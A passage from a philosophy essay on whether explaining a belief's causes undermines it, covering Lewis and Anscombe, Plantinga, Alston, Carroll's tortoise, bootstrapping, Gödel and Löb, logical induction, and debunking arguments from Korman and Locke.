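Earlier writers had used this kind of argument against much larger targets than Beth. In the 1947 edition of *Miracles*, C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, argued that naturalism refutes itself. Naturalism, as he used the term, is the view that nature is all there is, so every event, including every thought, results from earlier natural events. Lewis observed that we stop taking a belief seriously once we learn that it had an irrational cause. If a man thinks a black dog is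 dangerous only because a different black dog bit him as a child, his opinion is no guide to whether this dog is dangerous. Lewis turned this observation into a rule that a thought is worthless if irrational causes fully explain it. Since naturalists trace all thoughts to causes that do no reasoning, such as the movements of atoms, he concluded that they must regard every thought as worthless, including the thought that naturalism is true.

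Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher with no wish to defend naturalism, replied to Lewis at a meeting of Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1948. She said that he had failed to distinguish irrational causes from merely non-rational ones. We have learned from experience that irrational causes, such as prejudice and wishful thinking, lead people astray, but we have no similar experience that counts against beliefs caused partly by non-rational ones, such as the movement of atoms.

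She also distinguished the causes of a belief from its grounds. We can judge a written argument without knowing what was happening in its author's brain. If the premises support the conclusion, a complete account of the brain does not change that. Someone who asks "Why do you believe that?" may want to know the belief's grounds or its causes, and a full answer to one of these questions does not answer the other.

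Anscombe's reply defeats the argument as Lewis first gave it, and Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition. He now distinguished two meanings of "because". In "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", the word introduces a cause. In "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet", it introduces a ground for thinking he is ill. Lewis argued that reasoning requires both, since a person must see that her grounds support the conclusion and believe it as a result. If earlier physical events were enough to produce the belief, he could not see what this insight would contribute.

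The new argument is better because it concerns whether anyone believes things for good reasons, not just whether good reasons exist. Anscombe later thought it more serious too. But a physical process can respond to logical support. The student who could usually tell valid proofs from invalid ones did so with her brain, and seeing that a step follows may be something a brain does. A pocket calculator shows 12 because of its electric currents, and also because 7 + 5 is 12, since its designers arranged the circuits so that the currents would follow the rules of addition. Naturalism therefore doesn't contradict the claim that people reason well, though a naturalist still has to explain how human brains came to be arranged this way without a designer.

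### Plantinga on evolution

The usual account is natural selection, but the philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) that this account makes the naturalist's position worse. Let N be naturalism, E the claim that human minds evolved, and R the claim that those minds are reliable. His argument has four steps.

1. P(R|N and E) is low, or else we cannot say what it is.
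2. Anyone who accepts N and E and sees this has a reason to stop believing R.
3. Anyone who has a reason to stop believing R has a reason to doubt everything her mind has produced.
4. Her beliefs in N and E are among those products, so she has a reason to give them up too.

The first step depends on the fact that selection rewards behaviour. Plantinga imagined a prehistoric man, Paul, who wants to pet a tiger and believes the best way to do so is to run away from it. This false belief saves his life. If a belief's content makes no difference to survival, Plantinga thought, we may as well give it a 50% chance of being true. He later calculated that if someone has 1,000 such beliefs, all independent, the chance that at least three quarters are true is below 10⁻⁵⁸.

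The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the beliefs being independent. If all 1,000 came from one faculty that was equally likely to work well or to fail completely, the chance of reliability would be one half. Paul's false belief also helps him only because it is paired with an equally strange desire, and he would need a new pairing for snakes, cliffs and rotten meat. A creature that knows where the tiger is can use that one belief to flee, hide or warn its children. This is a good reason to expect evolved minds to be fairly reliable about tigers, but a weaker reason to trust them about metaphysical views such as naturalism.

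N, E and R could all be true even if R were very improbable given N and E, just as a fair shuffle can produce any particular hand of cards, and Plantinga didn't claim otherwise. A player can confirm an improbable hand by looking at it, and naturalists can likewise point to evidence besides N and E, including what biologists have found out about how eyes and brains work. Plantinga answered that they would be using their minds to defend the reliability of their minds, like someone who takes a drug that ruins most people's judgement and then relies on his own judgement to decide that he is unaffected.

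The comparison is fair only if step 1 gives as strong a reason for doubt as the drug does. We know what such drugs do to other people because we have compared their judgements with those of sober people. We have found no similar group of evolved creatures whose beliefs are mostly false. If we cannot estimate the probability in step 1, the naturalist lacks one kind of support for R but has not learned anything that counts against it.

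### Does the Strong Programme undermine itself?

Critics made a similar charge against David Bloor and his Edinburgh colleagues. If all beliefs have social causes, then by the tenet of reflexivity, so does belief in their Strong Programme. The critics concluded that Bloor could offer no reason to accept it, since by his own account he believed it because of his place in society.

Bloor had anticipated this charge in *Knowledge and Social Imagery*. He answered that it succeeds only if we assume that a belief with social causes must be false or unjustified. He was right to reject that assumption, because a cause undermines a belief only if we have some reason to think that beliefs with that cause tend to be wrong. Anscombe made the same point to Lewis about beliefs caused by atoms. A rival laboratory's ambition, for example, can make a field's results more reliable, and a sociologist who learned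 this about her own field would have more reason to trust it.

The charge is stronger against someone who holds, as Bloor did not, that evidence never influences belief, and who then offers case studies as evidence for this view. If he is right, the case studies cannot have persuaded him or anyone else. As in Beth's case, the theory could be true, but he contradicts himself when he says how he came to accept it.

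Other critics objected to Bloor's relativism. If there are only "locally credible reasons", then the reasons for accepting that claim are only locally credible too. Bloor could accept this, just as a fallibilist can accept that fallibilism might be wrong. He would contradict himself only if he claimed an absolute proof that there are no absolute proofs. But he is limited in what he can say to a reader who doesn't share his standards, since by his own account that reader may have equally good local reasons to disagree.

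The programme can meet the weaker condition because nothing in its four tenets implies that sociologists are unreliable. A sociologist who wants to go further and hold that her methods are reliable can study how often her discipline's past explanations have stood up, though she would have to use those same methods to do it.

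## Whether the demand for reliability leads to an endless regress

A sociologist who uses her discipline's methods to study its own record may want some other reason to trust those methods. That reason would depend on further methods, and she could want a reason to trust those too. According to the regress objection, this happens whenever anyone explains a belief, so no explanation is ever finished. To assess the objection, we need to separate three series that might be endless: causes, justifications, and attempts to show that a justification is good.

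### Causes, justifications and showing

The causes of a belief have earlier causes. In the tested world, the causes of the model's answer run back through the chemists' reports to their experiments and beyond. This series may not be endless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if every event had an earlier cause, there would be infinitely many past events, and there is good evidence that time began with the Big Bang. The reports are among the causes of the model's answer whether or not the series has a beginning.

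A regress of justifications is more worrying. Suppose a toxicologist believes that a compound is harmful only because she believes a report. If she has no right to believe the report, she has no right to the conclusion either. If her right to believe the report depends in the same way on another belief, and so on without end, it is hard to see how she could have a right to any of these beliefs.

To show that a belief is justified, a person usually gives an argument. A listener can then ask her to show that she is justified in believing its premises too.

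The regress objection depends on this last series, because step 2 requires someone to show that the evidence tracks the truth. But the objection's conclusion is about explanation, and it follows only if an explanation is incomplete until someone has shown that its premises are true.

A doubt about the evidence for an explanation is a reason to question whether the explanation is correct, not whether it is complete, as with the historian who relied on casebooks. An engineer who says that the chemists' reports led the model to answer "toxic" may need her training logs to convince a sceptic. But the logs did not cause the answer, so they are not a missing part of her explanation.

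Some regresses matter for one purpose and not for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a puzzle from the philosopher F. H. Bradley. Suppose we say that a ball is red because it is bound to the property of redness. We can then ask what it is for the ball and redness to be bound together, and any similar answer raises the same question again. These answers won't help someone who doesn't understand how anything can have a property, but someone who only wants to know what in the world makes "the ball is red" true can accept the first answer and ignore the rest.

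### Alston's diagnosis and Stroud's reply

In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, Alston examines a sceptical argument he adapts from the ancient Greek writer Sextus Empiricus. My belief is justified only if it satisfies a valid principle, such as the principle that people may believe what they seem to see unless they have reason to doubt it. The sceptic infers that I must also be justified in believing that such a principle exists. That further belief would have to satisfy a valid principle too, and I would have to be justified in believing that this principle exists.

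Alston accepts the sceptic's first claim and rejects the inference. For my belief to be justified, there only needs to be a valid principle that it satisfies. I would need to be justified in believing the principle only if I were also to be justified in a second belief, that my first belief is justified. In his words, "The regress never gets started." He compares the mistake to thinking that food can't nourish me unless I know that it isn't made of cardboard. Cardboard would not nourish me, but whether food does depends on what it is made of, not on what I know about it.

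Alston thinks that many philosophers confuse being justified with showing that one is. Alston's dog knows that a walk is coming because it sees him get out the chain, but it could not defend that conclusion to anyone. The regress objection rests on the same confusion and a second mistake. It assumes that a belief is justified only if someone has shown that it is, and that a belief can be explained only if it is justified.

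Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, argues that Alston separates the state of being justified too sharply from the activity of justifying. If someone insists on a surprising claim, gives reasons that plainly don't support it, and has no reply when we point this out, we would normally conclude that he isn't justified. Leite proposes that being justified is ordinarily a matter of being able to defend one's belief adequately when asked under appropriate conditions. He also thinks that people who give their reasons are often deciding what to base a belief on, rather than reporting an already settled fact about their psychology.

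Alston could explain the example by saying that the man's reasons are bad and that his failure to defend them merely reveals this. But even Leite's standard doesn't produce a regress, because it requires an adequate defence in appropriate conditions, which a person can give without answering every possible question.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, also argues against requiring people to be justified in believing that their sources are reliable. If seeing a tree justifies me in believing that it is there only when I am also justified in believing that sight is reliable, we can then ask why meeting both conditions should be enough, unless I am also justified in believing that meeting them leads to true beliefs. At some point a condition must be enough simply because it holds, and Alston asks why seeing the tree should not already be enough.

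Alston concedes that people can't have what he calls full reflective justification, in which they have shown that they are justified in every premise they use. Suppose I want to show that I am justified in believing that perception is reliable. I cite things I have perceived. To show that I am justified in believing those, I cite the principle that people may believe what they seem to see. But on his view, that principle is true only if perception is reliable, so I must again show that I am justified in believing that it is. He thinks that people have only a few basic sources of belief, so anyone who keeps answering the sceptic will soon argue in a circle. If he is right, the regress objection is wrong to assume that the series of justifications is endless.

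Stroud (1989), in *Understanding human knowledge in general*, was dissatisfied with any account that stops at beliefs being justified. He thought philosophers want to understand how people know anything about the world at all. Lecture notes from UC Davis emphasise that he wanted this understanding to be "completely general". A historian who explains how people learned about poisons can take knowledge of chemistry for granted, but a philosopher who wants to explain all knowledge of the world at once can't assume any of it.

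A reliabilist can tell this philosopher that if her senses are reliable, she knows a great deal, possibly including that her senses are reliable. Stroud thought she would still not understand how she knows these things, because she has only a conditional and wants to know whether the "if" part is true. Someone who trusts a crystal ball could make the same conditional claim about the ball.

Stroud is right that the conditional will not satisfy someone who wants an explanation that uses no knowledge of the world. But every explanation of how people know things uses some. Alston and Stroud therefore largely agree that no one can give such an explanation, but disagree about how much that matters. The engineer is not trying to explain all knowledge at once, so Stroud's point doesn't make her explanation incomplete.

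### Carroll's tortoise

Even someone who could defend every premise would still have to draw conclusions from them. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics as well as writing the Alice books, published a short dialogue about this in 1895. Achilles offers the Tortoise an argument:

A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

B. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

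Z. So those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept Z. He asks Achilles to persuade him that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept this as a further premise, C. The Tortoise does, but then asks why he should accept Z on the basis of A, B and C. Achilles adds premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they are still adding premises, and the Tortoise has not accepted Z.

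Achilles mistakenly treated a rule of inference as another premise. Someone who infers Z from A and B is using a rule. She need not also believe a sentence that describes the rule, and believing it would not be enough, because she would still have to draw the conclusion. A theorem prover is similar. It needs a program to apply rules to its file of axioms, even if the file also contains a description of those rules.

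Stating an assumption as a premise is often useful because readers can then check it. For example, "The chemists reported toxicity, so the compound is toxic" assumes that the chemists' reports are accurate, which might be false. But if a critic then asks for a premise that all of this supports the conclusion, and another that the longer list supports it, he is making the Tortoise's demand, which no evidence could satisfy.

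Carroll's dialogue shows that we must use some rules without first stating them as premises, but it doesn't show which rules are good. We might try to support a rule by using that same rule. Newman (2009), in *The No-Miracles Argument, reliabilism, and a methodological version of the generality problem*, discusses a distinction that some philosophers draw between two kinds of circular argument. A premise-circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises. A rule-circular argument uses a rule to reach the conclusion that the same rule is reliable. For example, induction has usually worked in the past, so by induction it will probably work next time. Defenders of rule-circular arguments often appeal to reliabilism and say that if induction is reliable, we can use it here without first showing that it is.

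But bad rules can support themselves too. One example is the rule that whatever has usually happened in the past will not happen next time. This rule has usually failed, so applying it to itself implies that it will succeed next time. A rule's support for itself is therefore no reason to prefer it to a rival that also supports itself.

### Where a chain of reasons could end

The regress of justifications is a problem in its own right, even though the objection about explanation doesn't depend on it. Zalabardo (2006), in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, reduces it to three assumptions:

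1. A true belief can be knowledge only if the believer has adequate evidence for it.
2. Adequate evidence consists of other beliefs that meet the same standard.
3. A belief cannot meet the standard through reasons that go round in a circle.

If all three are true, a person with finitely many beliefs knows nothing. Reliabilists reject the first assumption and say that a belief can come from a reliable process without the believer having evidence for it. Traditional foundationalists reject the second and say that some evidence, such as the experience of seeing red, is not a belief. Coherentists reject the third and hold that beliefs can support one another. Laurence BonJour, who invented Norman the clairvoyant, defended coherentism in the 1980s but later gave it up for the view that experience provides a foundation.

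Foundationalists have to say why a chain of reasons may stop where it does. In *Infinitism*, Klein imagines a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who holds that any belief formed on a Wednesday is justified without further reasons. No one accepts this, because beliefs formed on a Wednesday are no more likely to be true than those formed on a Friday. Klein argues that whatever feature a foundationalist proposes, we can ask whether beliefs with that feature are likely to be true. A foundationalist who answers "yes" has given a further reason, so the chain has not stopped. One who answers "no" or "I don't know" has made it harder to go on holding the belief.

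Klein accepts Alston's point that a claim can have good support even if no one has shown that it does. But he thinks that once someone has raised and understood the question of whether it does, the believer's right to go on believing is in question. This is plausible for a scientist whose colleague asks about her instrument. Even so, she may have had a right to her belief before anyone asked, and the explanation of how she came to hold it doesn't change.

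Coherentists don't end the chain of reasons at a basic belief, but beliefs can support one another and still be false. In the invented world, the firm's reports about animals and cells agree with each other and with the claim that the compound is toxic. A coherentist can reply that a larger set of beliefs, including independent tests, would expose the fraud. But Klein, following Ernest Sosa, points out that coherentists treat belonging to a coherent set as the feature that makes a belief justified. So we can ask them, as we asked the foundationalist, whether beliefs with that feature are likely to be true.

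Klein's own view is infinitism, which holds that there is always another reason to ask for. One objection is that nobody has time to give infinitely many reasons. Klein replies that a person only needs to give enough reasons for the situation she is in, though he doesn't say exactly how many that is. On his view, each reason makes her belief better justified, but never completely justified. He also thinks that giving a reason can create support that the reason itself doesn't yet have, so the support for a belief need not come from further down the chain of reasons.

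That last claim is hard to accept if the reason is a wild guess. But the philosophers Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson showed that an endless chain can at least give a claim a definite probability. Suppose each claim in the chain is 90% likely if the next one is true and 30% likely if it is false. Then

P(claim) = 0.9 × P(next claim) + 0.3 × [1 − P(next claim)] = 0.3 + 0.6 × P(next claim).

If the chain goes on forever in this way, every claim in it has a probability of 75%, since 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. Distant reasons hardly matter, because each step reduces the effect of later reasons to 60%. After ten steps, only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of the effect is left, so the first claim is about 75% likely whether the tenth reason after it is certainly true or certainly false.

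This answers the worry that an endless chain can't support anything, but it uses the figures 90% and 30% at every step. Those figures describe how strongly each claim depends on the next, which is close to what step 2 required someone to show. So even without a first reason, the chain depends on facts about how well each reason supports the claim it is given for. Foundationalists and coherentists depend on such facts too. On each view, a believer may benefit from these facts without having shown that they hold, and a sceptic who insists that they be shown will accept none of the views.

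### The fuel gauge

In 2000, Jonathan Vogel raised the question of whether a believer can show that a source is reliable by using that same source. In his example, Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge although she has never checked it. She sees that the gauge reads full, concludes that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge was right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

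The gauge in Vogel's example is reliable, which makes the case awkward for reliabilists, because every step Roxanne takes seems good by their standards. She sees the reading, bases her belief about the fuel on a reliable gauge, and does the rest by ordinary logic and induction. Yet she has obviously not tested the gauge. Vogel called her procedure bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

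To see what is wrong with it, suppose the gauge shows only whether the tank is more or less than half full, and is right half the time, at random. Roxanne checks it 100 times. The gauge is wrong about 50 times, but she scores it right all 100 times because she compares each reading with a belief she took from that reading.

She could instead lower a dipstick into the tank. The table gives the probability that the gauge passes all ten checks, assuming its errors are independent of the dipstick's.

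| What Roxanne checks the gauge against | If the gauge is always right | If it is right half the time | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own readings | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| A dipstick that is always right | 100% | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| A dipstick that is right 90% of the time | 35% | 0.1% | 357 |
| A dipstick that is right half the time | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

A perfect score against the gauge's own readings is no evidence that the gauge works, since a bad gauge would get one too. A perfect score against a fairly good dipstick is strong evidence, even though the dipstick is sometimes wrong. The last row shows that the check is useful only if the dipstick tracks the fuel, but it doesn't show that Roxanne must first prove that it does. If either instrument were giving random readings, the two would agree ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so their agreement is some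 evidence that both work. It would be much weaker evidence if they could share a fault, for example because a mechanic had marked the dipstick by reading the gauge.

Some tests of a source against itself are better than Roxanne's. Repeating a measurement, for example, can reveal random error, but not an error that is always the same. Roxanne could read the gauge several times while the car is parked to see whether the reading changes. A gauge that gives random readings would probably fail this test, but one stuck on full would pass every time.

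Roxanne can check her gauge with a dipstick, but she has to look at the dipstick too, so we can't check perception as a whole without relying on it. Alston considers an argument for the reliability of perception based on its record. He imagines checking a large number of other people's perceptual beliefs by looking for himself, and finding that 97% are true. He calls this argument epistemically circular because he relies on perception to get its premises, even though none of them states that perception is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* calls it surprising that he thinks such an argument can still justify its conclusion. He thinks so because the premises are justified if perception in fact justifies beliefs, whether or not he has already shown that it does. He admits that the argument could not persuade anyone who really distrusted perception.

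Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, objects that if epistemically circular arguments are allowed without restriction, people could use a crystal ball to certify the crystal ball. Alston could answer that the ball doesn't justify any beliefs, so the argument for it has no justified premises. But that answer doesn't help with Roxanne, because her gauge is reliable. Sosna thinks that requiring evidence at the start doesn't help either, because the argument would then have to assume its own conclusion.

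The likelihood ratio suggests a partial defence of Alston. When he checks what other people see by looking for himself, he could get a different result, as the missing 3% shows. His test is therefore more like taking repeated readings than like Roxanne's first procedure, and passing it is some evidence that perception is not random. It is no evidence against a sceptic's demon who deceives everyone in the same way, since agreement is just as likely if the demon exists. Alston's distinction between being justified and showing that one is doesn't depend on this argument.

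### Easy knowledge

In 2002, Stewart Cohen used examples like Roxanne's to pose a dilemma. Either a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable, or it can't. If it can't, we seem unable to gain any knowledge, because we would need knowledge from some source to find out whether any source is reliable. If it can, it seems too easy to learn that a source is reliable, which Cohen called the problem of easy knowledge.

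The problem can arise from a single observation. In the earlier example, Alice sees a red vase in good light. If her eyes can give her knowledge straight away, she knows that the vase is red. A red vase is not a white vase under a red lamp, so she can apparently infer that she is not looking at one. But she has not checked the lighting, and a white vase under a red lamp would look exactly the same.

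Roger White and others have argued that when a vase looks red to Alice, it becomes more likely that the vase is a trick, a white vase under a red lamp. Suppose a shop displays 1,000 vases. Of these, 100 are red and in ordinary light, 10 are tricks, and the other 890 don't look red. Before Alice looks at a vase chosen at random, the chance that it is a trick is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. When she sees that it looks red, the chance rises to 10 in 110, or about 9%. She can still be about 91% confident that it is red. But its red look can't be her reason for ruling out a trick, since that look is evidence for one. A trick is unlikely because the shop had few of them to begin with.

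This suggests that Alice can learn about the vase by looking only if something besides this experience already makes tricks unlikely. In a shop, she might know how often the owner uses coloured lamps. For perception as a whole, there may be no earlier evidence of that kind. Some philosophers conclude that we are entitled to trust our senses without evidence that they are reliable, while reliabilists say that our senses need only be reliable. On either view, Alice's justification for trusting her senses does not come from an inference about the vase. Cohen's second option is therefore less troubling than it looks, because we can say that a source gives us knowledge without also saying that we can use it to establish its own reliability.

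### Can a formal system show that it is reliable?

Mathematicians have worked out exactly what some systems can prove about themselves. A formal system T consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. The results below apply if a computer could list T's axioms and T includes enough arithmetic. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. In the early 1930s, the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to represent sentences and proofs as numbers, so that sentences of arithmetic can describe what T proves. Let Prov(P) be the sentence stating that T has a proof of P. T is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so let Con(T) be the sentence "not Prov(0 = 1)", which states that T is consistent.

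**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** If T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).

**Löb's theorem.** If T proves "if Prov(P), then P", then T proves P.

Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, means that a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic can't prove in advance that its proofs are trustworthy. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which was unproved in Löb's day, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Peano arithmetic can prove the statement "if Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

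Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's when P is 0 = 1. Since T proves that 0 = 1 is false, the sentence "if Prov(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" is equivalent in T to "not Prov(0 = 1)", which is Con(T). So if T proved Con(T), it would also prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem, and so be inconsistent.

Neither theorem gives a reason to doubt arithmetic. Mathematicians can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent by using a stronger theory, such as standard set theory. They can also add Con(T) to T as a new axiom. The resulting system proves that T is consistent but doesn't prove its own consistency, so they could add a further axiom, and so on without end. This is a regress of showing. But a proof in T is still a proof without the later systems, just as a belief, on Alston's account, can be justified without a defence.

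A system's proof of its own consistency would not be reassuring. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one stating that it is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system of this kind never proves that sentence, so anyone who found such a proof would know that the system was inconsistent. A system that proves its own inconsistency, however, may still be consistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then adding the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent produces a consistent system that proves its own inconsistency.

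These theorems don't rule out limited forms of self-trust. For any particular number n, such as a million, a consistent T can prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than n symbols, because there are only finitely many strings of that length and a proof in T can in effect check them all. In the 1980s Pavel Pudlák showed that such statements have much shorter proofs, whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Gödel's theorem allows this because Con(T) covers proofs of every length at once.

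Another way to avoid the theorems is to use probabilities. In the 2016 paper *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant, Jessica Taylor and three colleagues described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day as a theorem prover lists the consequences of a chosen theory. They treated the probabilities as prices, so a sentence with a probability of 70% costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if it is true. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

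The algorithm provably comes to trust its own later probabilities. Given that it will assign a sentence more than 90% next year, the probability it assigns today is at least about 90%, with an error that shrinks towards zero over time. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns what a system can prove, and this result is an approximate statement about probabilities. The threshold also has to be slightly blurred, so that a probability just above 90% counts only in part. Otherwise a sentence that refers to its own probability could cause a contradiction.

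When its theory is Peano arithmetic, the algorithm becomes almost certain that there is no contradiction up to any length it can compute, even a length far too long to check in the time available. But its probability that there is no contradiction of any length approaches a value between 0 and 1, so it never becomes certain of that.

This kind of self-trust is useful to a system that has to plan around its own future conclusions, but it is weak evidence that those conclusions are true. An inconsistent theory can prove anything, so it also has very short proofs that it contains no short contradictions. Merely finding such a proof therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, like Roxanne's perfect score. The result about probabilities requires a consistent theory but not a true one. If we run the algorithm once with Peano arithmetic and once with Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic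 is inconsistent, both runs come to trust their later probabilities and so ratify themselves in Taylor's sense, even though the second becomes practically certain of the false axiom.

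## When learning the cause of a belief gives a reason to doubt it

A believer who can't prove that her sources are reliable may still find out that one of them isn't. In Korman and Locke's *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, Nysha reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia, and believes it. She then learns that the author had never visited Namibia, read about it or met anyone who had been there, and that he made everything up so that he could publish a book. Nysha should give up her belief, even though it may be true.

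Philosophers call what Nysha learned an undercutting defeater, because it removes her support for the belief without supporting the opposite belief. A thorough survey that found no monarchs in Namibia would instead be a rebutting defeater. A debunking argument uses the causes of a belief to undercut it. Philosophers have aimed such arguments at belief in God, moral truths, colours, and even tables and chairs.

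### Explanations that are silent about reliability

Many accounts of a belief's causes give no reason to doubt it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes his belief and is a good reason for it, since Owen is usually a boy's name.

Other explanations name a cause without indicating whether it tends to produce true beliefs. Suppose a man believes that a certain mushroom is safe to eat because his grandfather told him so. If the grandfather studied fungi for a living, remembering this source can make the man more confident. If the grandfather was repeating a fairy tale, the man has reason to doubt the belief. "Your grandfather told you" is true in both cases, so it debunks the belief only if someone adds that the grandfather was a poor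 guide to mushrooms. Saying "You only believe that because your grandfather told you" rules out other causes, such as a field guide. This sounds more damaging, but it doesn't show that the grandfather was wrong about mushrooms.

The same is true of the model that answers "toxic". An engineer who traces the answer to certain reports in the training text has explained it without giving users a reason to distrust it. She gives them a reason if she adds that a firm invented the reports.

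A debunker therefore has to support a claim about reliability, which other people who explain beliefs don't have to do. If the historian of bloodletting concludes that the recoveries gave physicians no reason to trust the treatment, she has to show that patients recovered about as often without being bled. Step 2 of the regress objection was wrong about explanations in general, but something close to it holds for debunking arguments, because their conclusions are partly about reliability.

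White doubted that the causes of a belief do much on their own to undermine it. The experience of the philosopher G. A. Cohen helps show why. He studied at Oxford, where most of his fellow students accepted a distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. At Harvard most students rejected it. Cohen thought he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, and this troubled him. But he also knew that able people at Harvard had considered the arguments and disagreed with him, which would have been a reason for doubt whatever caused the disagreement.

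Disagreement probably explains most of Cohen's unease, but learning what caused a belief can add to the reasons for doubting it. If Cohen had been reassured by how many Oxford philosophers agreed with him, he should have been less reassured on learning that they had all taken the view from the same two teachers.

### Must the fact help to explain the belief?

In 1977 the philosopher Gilbert Harman compared two people making observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks a proton has gone by. The best explanation of why she thinks so includes the proton. Someone else sees children setting fire to a cat and immediately judges that this is wrong. We can apparently explain his judgement by his upbringing and psychology, without assuming that anything really is wrong.

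Later philosophers, whom Korman and Locke call explanationists, developed this contrast into a test for debunking. In its simplest form, a person's belief that p loses its support if she is not entitled to think that the fact that p helps explain her belief. Once Nysha learned about the author, she could no longer reasonably assume that someone had seen monarchs in Namibia and that this had led to the sentence in her book.

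This simple test fails for beliefs about the future. Sonny, for example, believes that the Sun will rise tomorrow. He realises that tomorrow's sunrise can't have caused his belief, yet he has no reason to give it up. Explanationists have tried to repair the test in several ways.

Korman and Locke once proposed that it is enough for some fact from the same domain to help explain the belief. Past sunrises help explain Sonny's belief, and they seem to belong to the same domain as tomorrow's. But every fact belongs to many domains. Tomorrow's sunrise is also a fact about the future, and no facts about the future explain Sonny's belief. If the explanation must include facts from every one of these domains, Sonny fails the test. If one domain is enough, Nysha passes it, because the author learned the word "Namibia" from other speakers, whose use of it goes back to the country itself, so a fact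 about Namibia is among the causes of her belief.

Another repair allows the fact and the belief to have a common cause. The past movements of the Earth and the Sun explain both Sonny's belief and tomorrow's sunrise. One difficulty is that the Big Bang is a distant cause of nearly everything, including Nysha's belief and any butterflies in Namibia. We might exclude such remote causes, but Korman and Locke also describe a case with a nearby common cause. Jack hears from a reliable source that a proton has passed through a cloud chamber, and without looking he believes that there is a streak in it. He then learns that a mad neuroscientist, who knew no physics, gave him this habit of thought because he liked the sound of "proton" and "streak". The proton caused both the streak and, through the report, Jack's belief, but he should give up the belief unless he has other evidence that protons leave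 streaks.

Korman and Locke now favour a repair that concerns the facts a person treats as her reasons. On their view, a belief loses its support if the believer is not entitled to think those facts support it, given everything else she ought to believe. Sonny's reasons are past sunrises, which do support his belief. Nysha's reason is a sentence in a book, which would normally support her belief but doesn't once she knows the author was making things up.

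They refer to reasons rather than causes in general because of cases like Sonya's. Sonya is in a bright room and doesn't know whether the light comes from lamps or an open skylight. She sees a switch marked "lights" in the "on" position and concludes that the lamps are on, but then learns that the switch controls a different room. If the lamps are on, they helped cause her belief, because she could not have seen the switch in the dark. Even the simple test might therefore allow her to keep her belief, although she has lost her only reason for it. The light helped her see the switch, but she did not treat it as evidence about the lamps.

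Korman and Locke's final version does not mention explanation. They still count it as explanationist, because they think a fact can be someone's reason for a belief only if it helps explain why she holds it. They also consider the worry that their principle is trivial, since everyone agrees that reasons should be good ones. They answer that it identifies two ways learning what caused a belief can matter. We may learn that a fact we relied on doesn't support the belief, or that we were never responding to the fact we thought we were. This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves little of Harman's idea that the fact itself must help explain the belief.

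Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, go further and argue that the causes of a belief matter only for what they reveal about the evidence. In their main example, a random cosmic event makes Gabby believe, as a child, that ripe Gala apples are red. The event also fixes the belief, so that no experience can strengthen or weaken it. As an adult she sees many ripe Gala apples, all of them red, and later finds out about the event. Bourget and Mendelovici think her belief is still justified by what she has seen, even though that isn't why she believes it.

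Gabby is much like Lehrer's lawyer, who had a sound argument for his client's innocence but accepted it only because of the cards. Goldman would presumably say that Gabby has good evidence about apples but doesn't hold her belief because of it, so the belief isn't justified. Korman and Locke say that undercutting applies to a belief's current grounds, and a believer may have other good grounds to fall back on. Gabby has other grounds, but her belief can't come to depend on them. Whether the cosmic event undermines her belief therefore depends partly on whether we are judging her evidence or how she came to believe.

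### Could the believer easily have been wrong?

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane has defended a different account, on which information undercuts a belief only by giving us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. An author who is making things up could easily have given Nysha a false belief, so what she learns gives her reason to doubt that her belief is safe. Sonny has no such reason for doubt, since the Sun rises tomorrow in every situation much like the actual one.

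This account makes basic moral beliefs hard to debunk. Many philosophers think that if torturing people for fun is wrong, it could not have been right. Suppose a debunker shows that natural selection made it almost inevitable that people would think it wrong. Then people could not easily have believed anything else, and the truth could not have been different. They could not easily have been mistaken, so the debunker's explanation makes the belief look safer.

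Korman and Locke object with a case from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Fred believes it because he remembers a mathematician telling him that it had been proved. In fact his informant belonged to a society of Fermat's descendants, who profit from the theorem's fame. They know nothing about any proof, but they tell as many people as they can that one exists. They targeted Fred, and they always reach the people they target. If the theorem is true, it could not have been false, and Fred could not easily have avoided hearing about it. So as long as he believes the theorem, he will think that his belief is safe. But he should stop believing it when he learns about the society.

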